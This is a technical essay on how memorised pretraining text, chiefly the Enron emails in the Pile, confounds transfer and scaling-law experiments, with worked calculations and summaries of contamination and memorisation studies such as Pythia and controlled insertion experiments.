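# Memorised Pretraining Text as a Confound in Transfer Experiments: The Pile and Other Public Corpora

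## Transfer experiments, the Pile and memorisation

A transfer experiment measures how much training on one kind of text or task improves a language model's performance on another. In *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Barnett (2024) took a model pretrained on the Pile, a large public collection of mostly English text, trained it further on a small sample of emails from the energy company Enron, and measured how well it then predicted Enron text. Better prediction suggests that more of the pretraining carried over to corporate email. But the Pile contains Enron emails, as Barnett notes. The model may therefore predict some emails well because it saw those same emails in pretraining, and the measurement counts this as transfer too.

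The target data is the text or task on which an experimenter measures transfer, including any fine-tuning set and its test set. Overlap is target text that also appears, exactly or almost exactly, in the pretraining corpus. Overlap involving the test data is called contamination.

### How a transfer experiment works

In a zero-shot experiment, the experimenter tests the pretrained model on the target with no further training and no examples. A few-shot experiment adds a few worked examples to the prompt but leaves the model's weights unchanged. In fine-tuning, the experimenter continues training on some of the target data, which changes the weights, and tests on the rest. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured the gain from pretraining as "effective data transferred", the extra target data that a model trained from scratch would need to match the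 pretrained one.

The usual yardstick is loss, the average cross-entropy per token (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each position the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A model's loss is about 0.69 if it gives every correct token a probability of one half, and zero if it gives every correct token a probability of one.

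Per-token losses on different kinds of text are hard to compare, partly because tokenisers cut them into pieces of different length. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) therefore prefer bits per byte, which is the loss multiplied by the number of tokens per byte and divided by ln 2. By their token counts, a loss of 2.0 comes to about 0.57 bits per byte on abstracts of US health research grants and about 2.35 on generated mathematics problems.

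"Zero-shot" describes the procedure and doesn't guarantee that the target is new to the model. The leaderboard on *The Pile*, EleutherAI's official web page for the corpus, lists zero-shot scores of 0.7177 bits per byte for GPT-3 and 1.2253 for GPT-2. Both scores have an asterisk for possible overlap with the test set, even though OpenAI trained neither model on the Pile.

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to measurements, that predicts loss from the scale of training: the number of parameters, the amount of data or both. Most are power laws, in which each doubling of an input removes a constant fraction of the loss that the input can still remove. Barnett used a form from earlier work on images:

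$$L(p,f) = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\,f^{-\beta} + E$$

Here *p* is the amount of pretraining, *f* is the amount of fine-tuning data, and the other letters are constants to be fitted. As *p* grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero and leaves *G*, the transfer gap, which is the shortfall on the target that remains however long pretraining runs. A small *G* suggests that the pretraining text and the target are close. *E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited scale. The equation has no term for target text that was already in the pretraining data, so any reduction in loss from recalling that text changes the fitted values of the other constants.

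### What is in the Pile

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released the Pile at the end of 2020. Gao and colleagues assembled its 825 GiB of text from 22 sources. The largest is a filtered sample of web pages (227 GiB), followed by a collection of pirated books called Books3 (101 GiB), program code from GitHub (95 GiB) and biomedical papers from PubMed Central (90 GiB). The smallest is the Enron emails (0.88 GiB). Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) explain in *Datasheet for the Pile* that these emails come from Enron's own servers, whose contents became public through the investigation into the company's accounting.

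Some of this text appears in training more often than its raw size suggests. Gao and colleagues repeated documents from some small sources and from sources they considered high-quality, especially academic text, to give them more weight. One pass over the Pile can therefore include up to three passes over a given source.

| Passes over the source in one pass over the Pile | Sources | Raw size |
|---|---|---|
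| 3 | English Wikipedia | 6 GiB |
| 2.5 | Project Gutenberg books | 11 GiB |
| 2 | PubMed Central, PubMed abstracts, arXiv papers, OpenWebText2 (pages linked from Reddit), Stack Exchange, US patent backgrounds, DeepMind Mathematics, Ubuntu chat logs, European Parliament proceedings, Hacker News, YouTube subtitles, PhilPapers, US health research grants, Enron emails | 314 GiB |
| 1.5 | Books3, FreeLaw court opinions, OpenSubtitles, BookCorpus2 | 171 GiB |
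| 1 | Filtered web pages (Pile-CC), GitHub | 322 GiB |

The Pile also contains accidental repeats. The team lacked the computer memory to remove duplicates across the whole corpus, so they removed them only within OpenWebText2 and within the web sample, the two sources most likely to contain them. They used MinHash, which estimates how much two documents have in common from short fingerprints, and found duplicate rates of 28% and 26% respectively. If a court opinion appeared both in FreeLaw and on a web page in the sample, both copies would have remained.

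The Pile's validation and test splits each contain 0.1% of the data. Its creators deleted verbatim copies of this text from the training set but warned that some duplicates may remain across the splits. They did not try to remove text that overlaps with outside benchmarks, because they reasoned that nobody could foresee every future benchmark, and they asked people who evaluate on other data to deal with the overlap themselves. Experimenters who test transfer on outside text are therefore responsible for all of the screening.

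### The Pythia models

GPT-Neo, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and several other early open models were trained on the Pile, but the Pythia suite is best suited to this question. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on the original Pile and once on a version with near-duplicates removed across all sources. Within each set, all models were trained on the same data in the same order. The team published 154 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for each model, along with tools that reconstruct which text was in each training batch. An experimenter can therefore find when a particular passage was used in training and compare the model just before and just after. EleutherAI has since added small models trained from other random seeds, under the name *PolyPythias*.

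The plain Pile is 334 billion tokens long and each Pythia run stopped at about 300 billion, so the plain models were not trained on roughly a tenth of it. But if the two copies of an Enron email fell at random places in the training order, the chance that training missed both is about one in a hundred.

Biderman and colleagues trained the deduplicated models for the same 300 billion tokens as the others, but the deduplicated corpus has only 207 billion. Training therefore took about one and a half passes and repeated nearly half of the text. Deduplication also keeps one copy of each document, so switching to these models reduces repetition but leaves the Enron emails in the training data.

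### Whether the Pile is still available

The Pile can still be downloaded only in part, and not from The Eye, the file archive whose address EleutherAI's page still gives. Gizmodo reported that The Eye took Books3 down after a copyright notice from Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group. This happened in July 2023, after copies had already spread across the internet, according to Quartz's *The pipeline that fed creative work into AI systems*. The rest of the Pile then disappeared from The Eye too, as monology, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, pointed out in *No longer downloadable (and solution!)*. The same user posted a reduced copy on Hugging Face, *Pile Uncopyrighted*, which leaves out Books3, BookCorpus2, OpenSubtitles, the YouTube subtitles and OpenWebText2.

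Those five sources make up about a quarter of the Pile, counting repeats. The reduced copy, which lacks them, is good enough for checking an email or a patent. But it can't show that a passage from a novel or a news article was absent from the Pile, since the passage may have been in the missing quarter.

Fuller copies exist. In early 2025 EleutherAI's *pile-standard-pythia-preshuffled* still listed about 600 GB of the tokenised files used to train the plain Pythia models. The University of Washington keeps the Pile on a computing cluster for its own researchers, according to Hyak's *The Pile*. Others use samples. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) reported no direct download and used excerpts that another group had published. Holding a full copy has also become legally awkward. In October 2026 Van der Sar, in *Ex-Meta Researcher Torrented Pirated Books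 Dataset*, reported testimony from a former Meta researcher who had deleted his copy. The authors and publishers suing Meta quote him as blaming "all this litigation", while Meta says he deleted it because he didn't need it.

New work has largely moved to other corpora. *It's All Training* (2026) names C4, ROOTS and FineWeb as the web collections that public research has mostly relied on, and KL3M, Common Pile and Common Corpus as newer collections with stricter rules on openness and provenance. EleutherAI presents the Common Pile, 8 TB of openly licensed and public-domain text, as the Pile's successor. Its paper *The Common Pile v0.1* introduced the corpus and two Comma models trained on it. The memorisation study *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) required models whose complete training data is public, so it used OLMo 3, whose pretraining corpus is Dolma 3, along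 with Comma and a Danish model built on Comma.

There are few options because most developers publish model weights without the training data. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) rules out Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama for this reason. It also leaves out Amber and Apertus, whose developers published scripts for collecting the data. Links die and pages change, so a script run today may not collect the same text. The Pile is old and its models are weak by current standards, but it is small enough to search in full (a search index for Dolma 3 is 52 TB) and comes with a matched set of models. I expect it to remain the standard example for studying this confound for some time.

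### What memorisation means

A model has memorised a text, in the sense needed here, if it does better on the text because the text was in its training data. The "because" calls for a comparison with a model that never had the text. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, write the comparison down as

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[M(A(S),x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\,[M(A(S'),x)]$$

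where *A(S)* is the model that results from training on a set of documents *S*, and *M* is its performance on document *x*. The first term averages over models trained with *x* (the IN models) and the second over models trained without it (the OUT models). The definition is still in use: *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates it almost unchanged.

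To estimate it, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document therefore had around 100 IN models, which had trained on it, and 300 OUT models, which had not. They measured performance as the share of next tokens a model predicted correctly. On an announcement written in all capital letters, the IN models beat the OUT models by 65 percentage points. On a stock-options notice that a website had published in many near-identical versions, the difference was under 4 points, because the OUT models had learned the wording from the other versions.

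Because of that last result, the definition needs to be applied to the Pile with care. Removing one of two copies of an Enron email may hardly change the model, so the email would get a memorisation score near zero even though the model has memorised it well. Transfer experimenters need to compare the model with one trained on the Pile minus every copy of the target.

Overlap is one of several ideas that are easy to confuse with memorisation. Two bodies of text overlap when they share passages, which can be checked without running a model. Overlap makes memorisation possible, but a model may have been trained on a passage once among 300 billion tokens and retained nothing measurable of it.

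*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) counts a training passage as extractable if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly. A model can fail this test and still predict the passage much better than it would have without training on it, and that improvement is enough to distort the loss in a transfer experiment.

A model overfits when its overall performance on unseen text gets worse while its performance on the training text keeps improving. Zhang and colleagues' models began to overfit after about 5 of 60 passes over the data. Models can memorise passages before they overfit. Prashanth and colleagues found that the number of passages the largest deduplicated Pythia model could reproduce grew throughout training, while Biderman and colleagues saw no evidence that the second pass over the data hurt benchmark scores. A validation curve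 that shows no overfitting is therefore not evidence that a model hasn't memorised the target.

### Why a low loss proves nothing by itself

No model has trained on a log file written yesterday, but if its lines run "entry 4017", "entry 4018", "entry 4019" and so on for a page, any competent model will predict the rest almost perfectly after a few lines. Prashanth and colleagues call this reconstruction. The model has learned the pattern and continues it, so it would pass the extraction test on a sequence that never appeared in training. A new program that opens with a standard software licence is a slightly different case, because the header has very low loss only as a result of the same text appearing at the top of a great many other files.

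A text with a higher loss can be the one the model has partly memorised. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that a log file has a loss of 0.1 whether or not it was in the training data, and that a rambling email has a loss of 2.5 for a model trained on it and 3.2 for a model that wasn't. Memorisation lowers the email's loss by 0.7 and doesn't affect the log file's. An experimenter who has only the trained model sees 0.1 and 2.5, and can't tell from those figures which one memorisation has lowered.

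This matters because experimenters use Enron's emails as a stand-in for other email. They want to know how well a pretrained model will do on a domain it hasn't met, and how much new data it would take to do better. Barnett proposes using the fitted transfer gap to choose the cheaper way to improve a model, which is more pretraining when the gap is small and collecting target data when it is large. If recall has made the gap look small, a company that follows this advice will collect too little of its own email, and the model will perform only at its OUT level on that email.

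## How recalled text inflates measured transfer

Recall lowers a model's loss on the target text. How much this distorts measured transfer depends on how the experimenter calculates transfer from loss, and the same error in loss affects the two standard measures very differently.

### Effective data transferred

Hernandez and colleagues studied transfer from English text to Python code. They trained models of many sizes from scratch on varying amounts of Python to measure how loss falls as the data grows. They then fine-tuned models pretrained on text and estimated how much Python a from-scratch model of the same size would need to reach the same loss. They called this amount the total effective data, $D_E$. Subtracting the Python used in fine-tuning, $D_F$, gives the effective data transferred, $D_T$. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of fine-tuning data, $D_T$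 was about 1,000 times $D_F$.

When fine-tuning data was scarce, the results followed a simple formula:

$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,(N)^{\beta}$$

Both amounts of data are measured in characters. *N* is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and token positions. The fitted constant *k* sets the overall level of transfer, while α and β set how fast it grows with fine-tuning data and model size, respectively. For text to Python the fit gave *k* = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38, so making the model ten times larger multiplies the effective data by about 2.4, and using ten times as much fine-tuning data multiplies it by about 1.5. Hernandez and colleagues read a small α as a sign that two kinds of text are close. "Scarce" here means at most a tenth of the data that would bring a model of that size within about 1% of its best possible loss.

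### The law with a transfer gap

The other measure is the transfer gap *G* in Barnett's equation:

$$L(p,f) = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\,f^{-\beta} + E$$

*A* sets how much of the loss pretraining can remove, α how quickly it does so, and β how quickly fine-tuning data lowers the loss. In the formula for $D_T$, α is instead the exponent on fine-tuning data and β the exponent on model size.

Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021), in *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, derived the form of this equation with image models, which they pretrained on computer-generated scenes and fine-tuned on photographs. With more synthetic images the error fell and then levelled off. With more photographs it kept falling as a power law, however much pretraining came before. They therefore multiplied a pretraining factor that has a floor by a fine-tuning factor that has none:

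$$L(n,s) = \delta\,(\gamma + n^{-\alpha})\,s^{-\beta}$$

Here *n* is the number of synthetic images, *s* is the number of photographs, γ sets the floor and δ is an overall scale. Mikami and colleagues left out irreducible loss for simplicity, but Barnett's version includes it. The papers also define "transfer gap" differently. Mikami and colleagues use it for the error that remains at a given number of photographs, δγ*s*<sup>−β</sup>, which shrinks as photographs are added, while Barnett uses it for a constant, *G*.

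It is possible to get effective data out of this law too, by asking what amount $f_2$ would give a model with no pretraining the loss that a pretrained model reaches with $f_1$:

$$f_2 = f_1\left(\frac{A+G}{A\,p^{-\alpha}+G}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The solution printed in Barnett's appendix has an error that makes $f_2$ smaller than $f_1$. In this formula, *p* is 1 for a model with no pretraining. I wouldn't use the formula with the fitted constants, though, because it extrapolates a long way from the earliest checkpoint, which had already trained on 537 million tokens. For a model with no pretraining and 1,100 tokens of fine-tuning data, the Enron fit predicts a loss of about 61, whereas guessing evenly among about 50,000 possible tokens gives less than 11.

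### How recall gets in

Recalled text inflates measured transfer most directly when the test set overlaps with the pretraining data. In an experiment that measures loss, the model predicts every token of the test text, so any passage it recalls lowers the loss. Tasks with separate questions and answers are less simple, because pretraining may have included only the questions. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, don't count questions alone as contamination, except in tests of how well a model predicts plain text.

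Studies disagree on whether training on test questions without their answers raises scores. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) trained GPT-2 models either on the text of test items or on the text together with the answers. A survey, *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024), summarises the result as a clear gain on all four datasets. For programming tasks, *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared scores on items from the public training data of the large models LLaMA and StarCoder with scores on hand-altered versions. Scores were 6% to 22% higher when the training data had paired each input with its output, but there was no significant difference when it had included only inputs, only outputs, or both in separate places.

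Yang and colleagues point out that the GPT-2 study had only three trials and no significance tests, and that its English inputs resemble their outputs far more than a description resembles a program. The second point seems more important to me, since a news article contains much of the wording of its summary. Their own comparison has a weakness too, because the alterations changed about a fifth of the tokens, and altered code may be harder for a model simply because it is less natural, even though the team matched length and complexity.

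Overlap between the pretraining data and the fine-tuning set can inflate measured transfer even if the test set is new, because the model has trained on more target data than the experimenter counts. Barnett's largest fine-tuning set was 1,100 tokens, but a fully pretrained model had already trained on at least 100,000 times as much Enron text in the Pile. Its starting loss is therefore lower than it would be on an unfamiliar company's email, and it gains less from a little more Enron text.

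Palavalli and colleagues measured how much such text can help. They split each dataset into three equal parts and gave GPT-2 Large extra pretraining on either the test part or a second part. They then fine-tuned both models on the third. On summarisation the two models generally scored about the same, so most of the gain came from training on that kind of text rather than from seeing the test items. GPT-2's original training data isn't public and may already have included some of those items, which would narrow the difference. Even so, an experimenter who wants to know what general text contributes to an unfamiliar domain needs more than a new test set.

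A model can also recall the documents on which test questions are based. Suppose someone writes reading questions about a Wikipedia article. A search of the Pile for the questions finds nothing, but the Pile includes Wikipedia, so a model trained on it may answer from memory without using the passage provided. This raises the score on a reading test, though such recall would be legitimate on a test of general knowledge. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a set of English-French models, calls this indirect leakage and advises using different sources for pretraining and evaluation, because the benefit is hard to separate from real ability afterwards.

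### A simple model of the inflation

A small calculation shows how much damage recall can do. The model is this reference's own and is deliberately crude. Let *q* be the share of test tokens that the model predicts from recall, $L_r$ its average loss on those tokens, and $L_c$ the clean loss, which it would have had without any overlap. The observed loss is a weighted average:

$$L_{obs} = (1-q)\,L_c + q\,L_r$$

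If a model's loss is 2.0 on clean tokens and 0.2 on recalled ones, and a tenth of the tokens are recalled, the observed loss is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.82. This is 9% below the clean loss, which looks tolerable.

To convert it to effective data, suppose that a model trained from scratch follows $L = E + B\,D^{-b}$, where *D* is the amount of target data, *B* is a constant and *b* is the data exponent. Solving for *D* at the two losses and dividing gives

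$$\frac{D_{obs}}{D_{clean}} = \left(\frac{L_c - E}{L_{obs} - E}\right)^{1/b}$$

With *E* = 1.5, the clean model's loss is 0.5 above the irreducible loss and the observed model's is 0.32 above it. With *b* = 0.16, close to the fine-tuning exponent Barnett found for Enron, the apparent effective data is (0.5/0.32)<sup>1/0.16</sup> ≈ 16 times the true figure.

| Share of test tokens recalled | Observed loss | Apparent effective data, relative to the true figure |
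|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.982 | 1.3 times |
| 2% | 1.964 | 1.6 times |
| 5% | 1.910 | 3.5 times |
| 10% | 1.820 | 16 times |
| 20% | 1.640 | about 2,900 times |

At 28% the observed loss falls below 1.5, and no amount of target data would match it.

These figures are for total effective data, $D_E$. If pretraining really supplied most of that total, the measured $D_T$ grows by nearly the same factor. If it supplied none, the true $D_T$ is zero, but the experimenter would report a transfer of about 15 times the size of the fine-tuning set.

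The magnification has two causes. First, the exponent is small. At *b* = 0.16, a model trained from scratch needs about 76 times the data to halve its distance from the irreducible loss *E*, so anything else that halves the distance looks like 76 times the data. Second, the same error has a larger effect when the clean loss is closer to *E*. An error that lowers the measured loss by 0.01 adds about 13% to effective data when the clean loss is 0.5 above *E*, and nearly doubles it when the clean loss is only 0.1 above. Hernandez and colleagues had the same problem without any recall. With plenty of Python data, their loss curves nearly overlapped, so small variations in performance could change the estimate a great deal. They suspect this is one reason their formula stopped fitting there.

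The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The recalled tokens would otherwise have been as hard as the rest. If they are signatures and legal notices with a clean loss of 1.0, the overall loss drops only to 1.92 and the inflation is about 3 times.
- Recall survives fine-tuning.
- The model trained from scratch has no overlap with the test set. If its training data contains the same test passages, both sides of the comparison benefit.
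- The loss curve is a power law with known *E* and *b*. Setting *E* to zero and choosing *b* to keep the same slope at a loss of 2.0 gives an inflation of about 11 times, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the assumed floor.

### What recall does to the transfer gap

The same weighted average can go into the transfer-gap law. If *q* and $L_r$ are the same at every checkpoint and every fine-tuning size, the observed loss becomes

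$$L_{obs} = (1-q)(A\,p^{-\alpha}+G)\,f^{-\beta} + (1-q)E + q\,L_r$$

In the worked example, *A* and *G* shrink by a tenth, *E* falls from 1.5 to 1.37, and the exponents don't change. So an error that multiplies effective data by 16 barely changes the transfer gap. Effective data depends on a comparison with a model that has no recall, whereas every run in the transfer-gap fit has the same recall, and most of its effect goes into *E*. In an extreme case, the fitted irreducible loss fell from 3.594 to 0.0347 when Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues put 316 copies of a test set into pretraining (*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, 2026).

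But recall is unlikely to be constant in a real experiment. Barnett varied *p* by taking 15 checkpoints from one training run. The earliest had been trained on about 0.2% of the final token count, which could have included very few of the Enron emails, while the last had been trained on nearly all of them. Recall therefore probably grew with pretraining, and the extra improvement can only appear in the equation as transfer.

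| How recall changes | Likely effect on the fit |
|---|---|
| Constant throughout | *E* falls; *A* and *G* shrink slightly |
| Grows with pretraining | *G* falls, and α may fall because the curve levels off later |
| Grows with fine-tuning | β rises or *E* falls |
| Fades with fine-tuning | β falls or *E* rises |

The effect on *G* can be large. With 1,100 tokens of fine-tuning data and β = 0.16, the factor *f*<sup>−β</sup> is about 0.33, so a gap of *G* = 0.6 adds 0.2 to the loss. If recall in the later checkpoints lowers the loss by 0.05 and the fit attributes all of that to *G*, then *G* drops by a quarter, to about 0.45.

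Different sets of constants can describe the same data, so it is hard to predict how a real fit would divide the error. Barnett tried the law with and without *E* on a set of invented biographies, and the prediction errors were identical to five decimal places. Mikami and colleagues had a similar problem with the size and the exponent of the pretraining term, and fixed the size at 0.48 to estimate the exponent. A good fit is therefore no evidence that *G* is free of recall.

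### Memorising a test item and exploiting it

Recalling a passage directly lowers the loss on it. On a task with right and wrong answers, the model also has to use what it memorised. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, ran an early controlled test of whether models do this. They pretrained BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words, on Wikipedia mixed with labelled examples from a classification task, such as film reviews with a sentiment score. The examples included the task's training set and a random half of its test set (the "seen" half). They then fine-tuned the model on the same training set and tested it on both halves of the test set.

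Both measures are differences in accuracy between seen and unseen items. Memorisation ("mem") is the difference before fine-tuning, when the model fills in a hidden label. Exploitation ("expl") is the difference after fine-tuning, when the model does the task. The fine-tuning set was in the pretraining data for both seen and unseen items, so exploitation leaves out any benefit from that overlap.

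With 200 copies of the film-review data and 60 million tokens of Wikipedia, memorisation reached 60 percentage points and exploitation almost 40. With 100 copies and 600 million tokens, memorisation was still 15 points but exploitation was under 1, so a test for memorisation can come back positive when the task score is barely inflated. But when the copies came in the first third of pretraining, exploitation rose to as much as 17 points and exceeded memorisation, so the label-filling test missed some of what the model had retained. When they came in the last third, the model still filled in many labels correctly but gained nothing on the task. This was partly because the learning rate was falling, since both measures rose for late copies when Magar and Schwartz held the rate constant.

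They also distinguished the number of copies in the corpus from the number of times the model saw the text in training. Ten copies read five times gave 6.9 points of exploitation, close to the 7.7 from fifty copies read once and well above the 2.1 from ten copies read once. An experimenter using the Pile should therefore count its deliberate repeats and any extra passes, as well as the copies a search finds.

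The numbers don't carry over to current models, because the corpora were tiny, 100 copies is far more than most test sets get, and BERT isn't trained to continue text. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) also objects that this and other early studies didn't remove existing test items from the data for their clean baseline. That matters less here because the split was random, so a stray copy in Wikipedia is equally likely to come from either half.

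Later results are mixed on whether fine-tuning hides recall or brings it out. Yang and colleagues found that a small GPT-2 lost its advantage on contaminated items after 50 passes over up to 100,000 fine-tuning examples, but kept it after a few passes over 500 examples. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, added five copies of a school mathematics test and a programming test near the start of 25 billion tokens of further pretraining. The contaminated models' lead rose sharply and then almost disappeared. Fine-tuning on clean training examples brought back a lead of more than 2 points in most models. The lead hardly changed on different problems testing the same skills, so the gain was not a general improvement. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, raised the lead on both sets of problems. The error bars leave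 out variation between training runs, so any single 2-point lead is weak evidence, though the pattern was broadly similar in two model families.

Schaeffer and colleagues pretrained small models with different numbers of copies of a competition mathematics test, then fine-tuned them on the separate training problems. Fine-tuning lowered the test loss for models pretrained with fewer than 10 copies and raised it for those pretrained with more than 10. The loss rose because the models forgot memorised solutions faster than they improved at mathematics, though most of them did get better on altered problems. An experimenter who didn't know about the copies would conclude from the higher loss that fine-tuning on the training problems makes a model worse at the test.

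## How much recall to expect from a given model and corpus

Searching a pretraining corpus takes time, so it helps to judge first whether overlap is likely to matter. How much of a text a model recalls depends mainly on the model's size, how many copies of the text it trained on, when in training those copies appeared, and how much other text it trained on.

The amount of training is easiest to compare across models as a multiple of the compute-optimal amount, which DeepMind researchers found in 2022 with their Chinchilla model to be about 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with one billion parameters, that is 20 billion tokens. Developers now usually train on many more. OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.46 trillion tokens, or 17.5 times the compute-optimal amount.

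### Early measurements on the Pile

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) prompted GPT-Neo models of 125 million to 6 billion parameters (the largest is GPT-J) with passages from the Pile and checked whether each model produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Highly repeated passages are rare, so they sampled equal numbers of passages at each level of repetition, from a few copies to about 900. The share of passages a model completed rose linearly with the logarithms of model size, number of copies and prompt length. Each tenfold increase in model size raised the share by 19 percentage points. GPT-J completed 33% of passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after 450.

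Some passages are easy to complete without having seen them, so Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

These percentages come from a sample full of repeated text, so they are weak evidence of how often a model recalls an ordinary passage. In a random sample of the Pile, GPT-J completed about 7% of 1,000-token passages and GPT-2 about 2%. Carlini and colleagues estimate that at least 1% of the Pile is extractable from GPT-J but not from GPT-2.

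Meta trained its OPT models on part of the Pile and many new sources, after removing duplicates. OPT with 66 billion parameters completed a smaller share of the Pile passages than GPT-Neo with 125 million. Carlini and colleagues had no access to OPT's training data, so they couldn't tell whether the cleaning had reduced recall or whether the data had changed enough that OPT memorised other things. An experimenter who reads that a model was "trained on the Pile" therefore needs to find out which version of the Pile that was.

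If a small model reproduces a passage, a larger one trained on the same data very likely does too, but a small model's failure is only weak evidence about the larger one. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, compared the Pythia models using the 32-token extraction test described earlier. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, had memorised 96% of the passages that the 70-million-parameter model had, but those made up only 20% of everything the largest model had memorised. The 6.9-billion-parameter model had memorised only 80% of what the largest had. A checkpoint of the largest model from about a sixth of the way through training reproduced half of the passages that the finished model reproduces from the data seen up to that point.

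### Estimating recall from the order of training

A transfer experimenter needs to know how much training on a passage lowered the model's loss on it, which exact completion doesn't measure. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) shows how to estimate this for the Pythia models from the published order of their training batches, without training new models.

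Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model's loss on a batch is 2.60 just before it trains on the batch and 2.50 some time later. The model was also improving at text in general. If its loss on validation text fell from 2.62 to 2.57 over the same period, general improvement accounts for 0.05 of the drop, and memorisation of the batch for the other 0.05. Economists call this method difference-in-differences:

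$$\hat{\tau}_{g,c} = \left(\bar{Y}_c(g) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(g)\right) - \left(\bar{Y}_c(\infty) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(\infty)\right)$$

Here *g* is the step at which the model trains on the batch, *c* is the later checkpoint, and *Ȳ* is the average log-likelihood of the text, where higher is better. ∞ marks validation text, which the model never trains on.

The method assumes that, without training on the batch, the model's performance on it would have followed the same trend as its performance on validation text. It also assumes that the batch had no effect before the model trained on it. An earlier copy of the same text breaks the second assumption, because the "before" measurement already includes some recall. Lesci and colleagues used the deduplicated Pythia models to reduce problems of this kind. If an Enron email appeared twice in the Pile without deduplication, applying the method to the second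 copy would measure only the recall which that copy added.

Larger models memorised more and retained it longer, while the 70-million-parameter model retained nothing measurable. On average, memorisation of a batch faded for about 25,000 training steps, or 52 billion tokens, and then levelled off. By the end of the first pass over the data, memorisation was no longer detectable for many batches and was strongest for the most recent ones.

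Lesci and colleagues estimated each effect from about 100 sequences out of roughly a million, because running every checkpoint on all the data would have taken too much compute. Their results are therefore averages, and a model may still recall a particular email from a batch that shows no detectable effect.

### Copies and model size

Controlled experiments, in which researchers insert known text into the training data, give clearer figures. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on educational web pages mixed with items from seven multiple-choice tests, including the correct answers. They inserted groups of items 4, 12, 36 or 144 times at random places and held out another 10,000 items. They removed near-duplicates, which would have let a model answer a held-out question from an inserted one. As a check, they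 tested a heavily contaminated model and a clean one on held-out items, and the two scored almost the same (42.2% and 41.9%).

The table gives accuracy, in per cent, for models at compute-optimal training:

| Parameters | Held out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
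| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Four copies added about 6 points for the smallest model and nearly 16 for each of the two largest. Roughly doubling model size, from 350 million to 774 million parameters, added much less on held-out items. In preliminary runs, a single copy often added one or two points, too little to distinguish from noise. Bordt and colleagues estimate that a single copy could add as much as 3 points at compute-optimal training.

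These gains apply only to items that were in the training data. If 5% of a test's items overlap with that data and the model gains 16 points on them, the overall score rises by 0.8 points. With the Enron emails, nearly all of the target overlaps, so the average gain is close to the gain on the overlapping items.

In that table, larger models also trained on more text. When Bordt and colleagues gave every model the same 7 billion tokens, the gain from four copies rose from 5 points at 124 million parameters to 20 points at 1.6 billion. Storage capacity may be part of the reason. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that the amount a model can memorise grows roughly in proportion to its parameter count, and that larger models memorise faster even when the data has no patterns to learn.

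Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, extended this kind of experiment to larger models and other kinds of text. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each combination, they trained one standard model and one whose data also contained book passages, invented biographies, chats and test items. After searching the web text for existing copies, they randomly assigned each text to be inserted between 0 and 256 times. The standard model shows how well a model of that size performs without the insertions, and the texts assigned 0 copies show whether inserting the other texts improved performance on those left out.

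The 8-billion-parameter models recalled more than the 1-billion-parameter ones at every number of copies, and their recall became measurable at fewer copies. Among models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy was enough to raise accuracy on PopQA (factual questions), HellaSwag (choosing the likely next event in a scene) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). But for book passages, methods for telling seen text from unseen text did barely better than guessing at one copy, even on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens.

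Recall also showed up in loss with fewer copies than it took to show up in exact reproduction. For passages from recent Wikipedia articles, four copies lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's loss by a statistically significant amount, but the model needed 16 copies to reproduce significantly more of them word for word.

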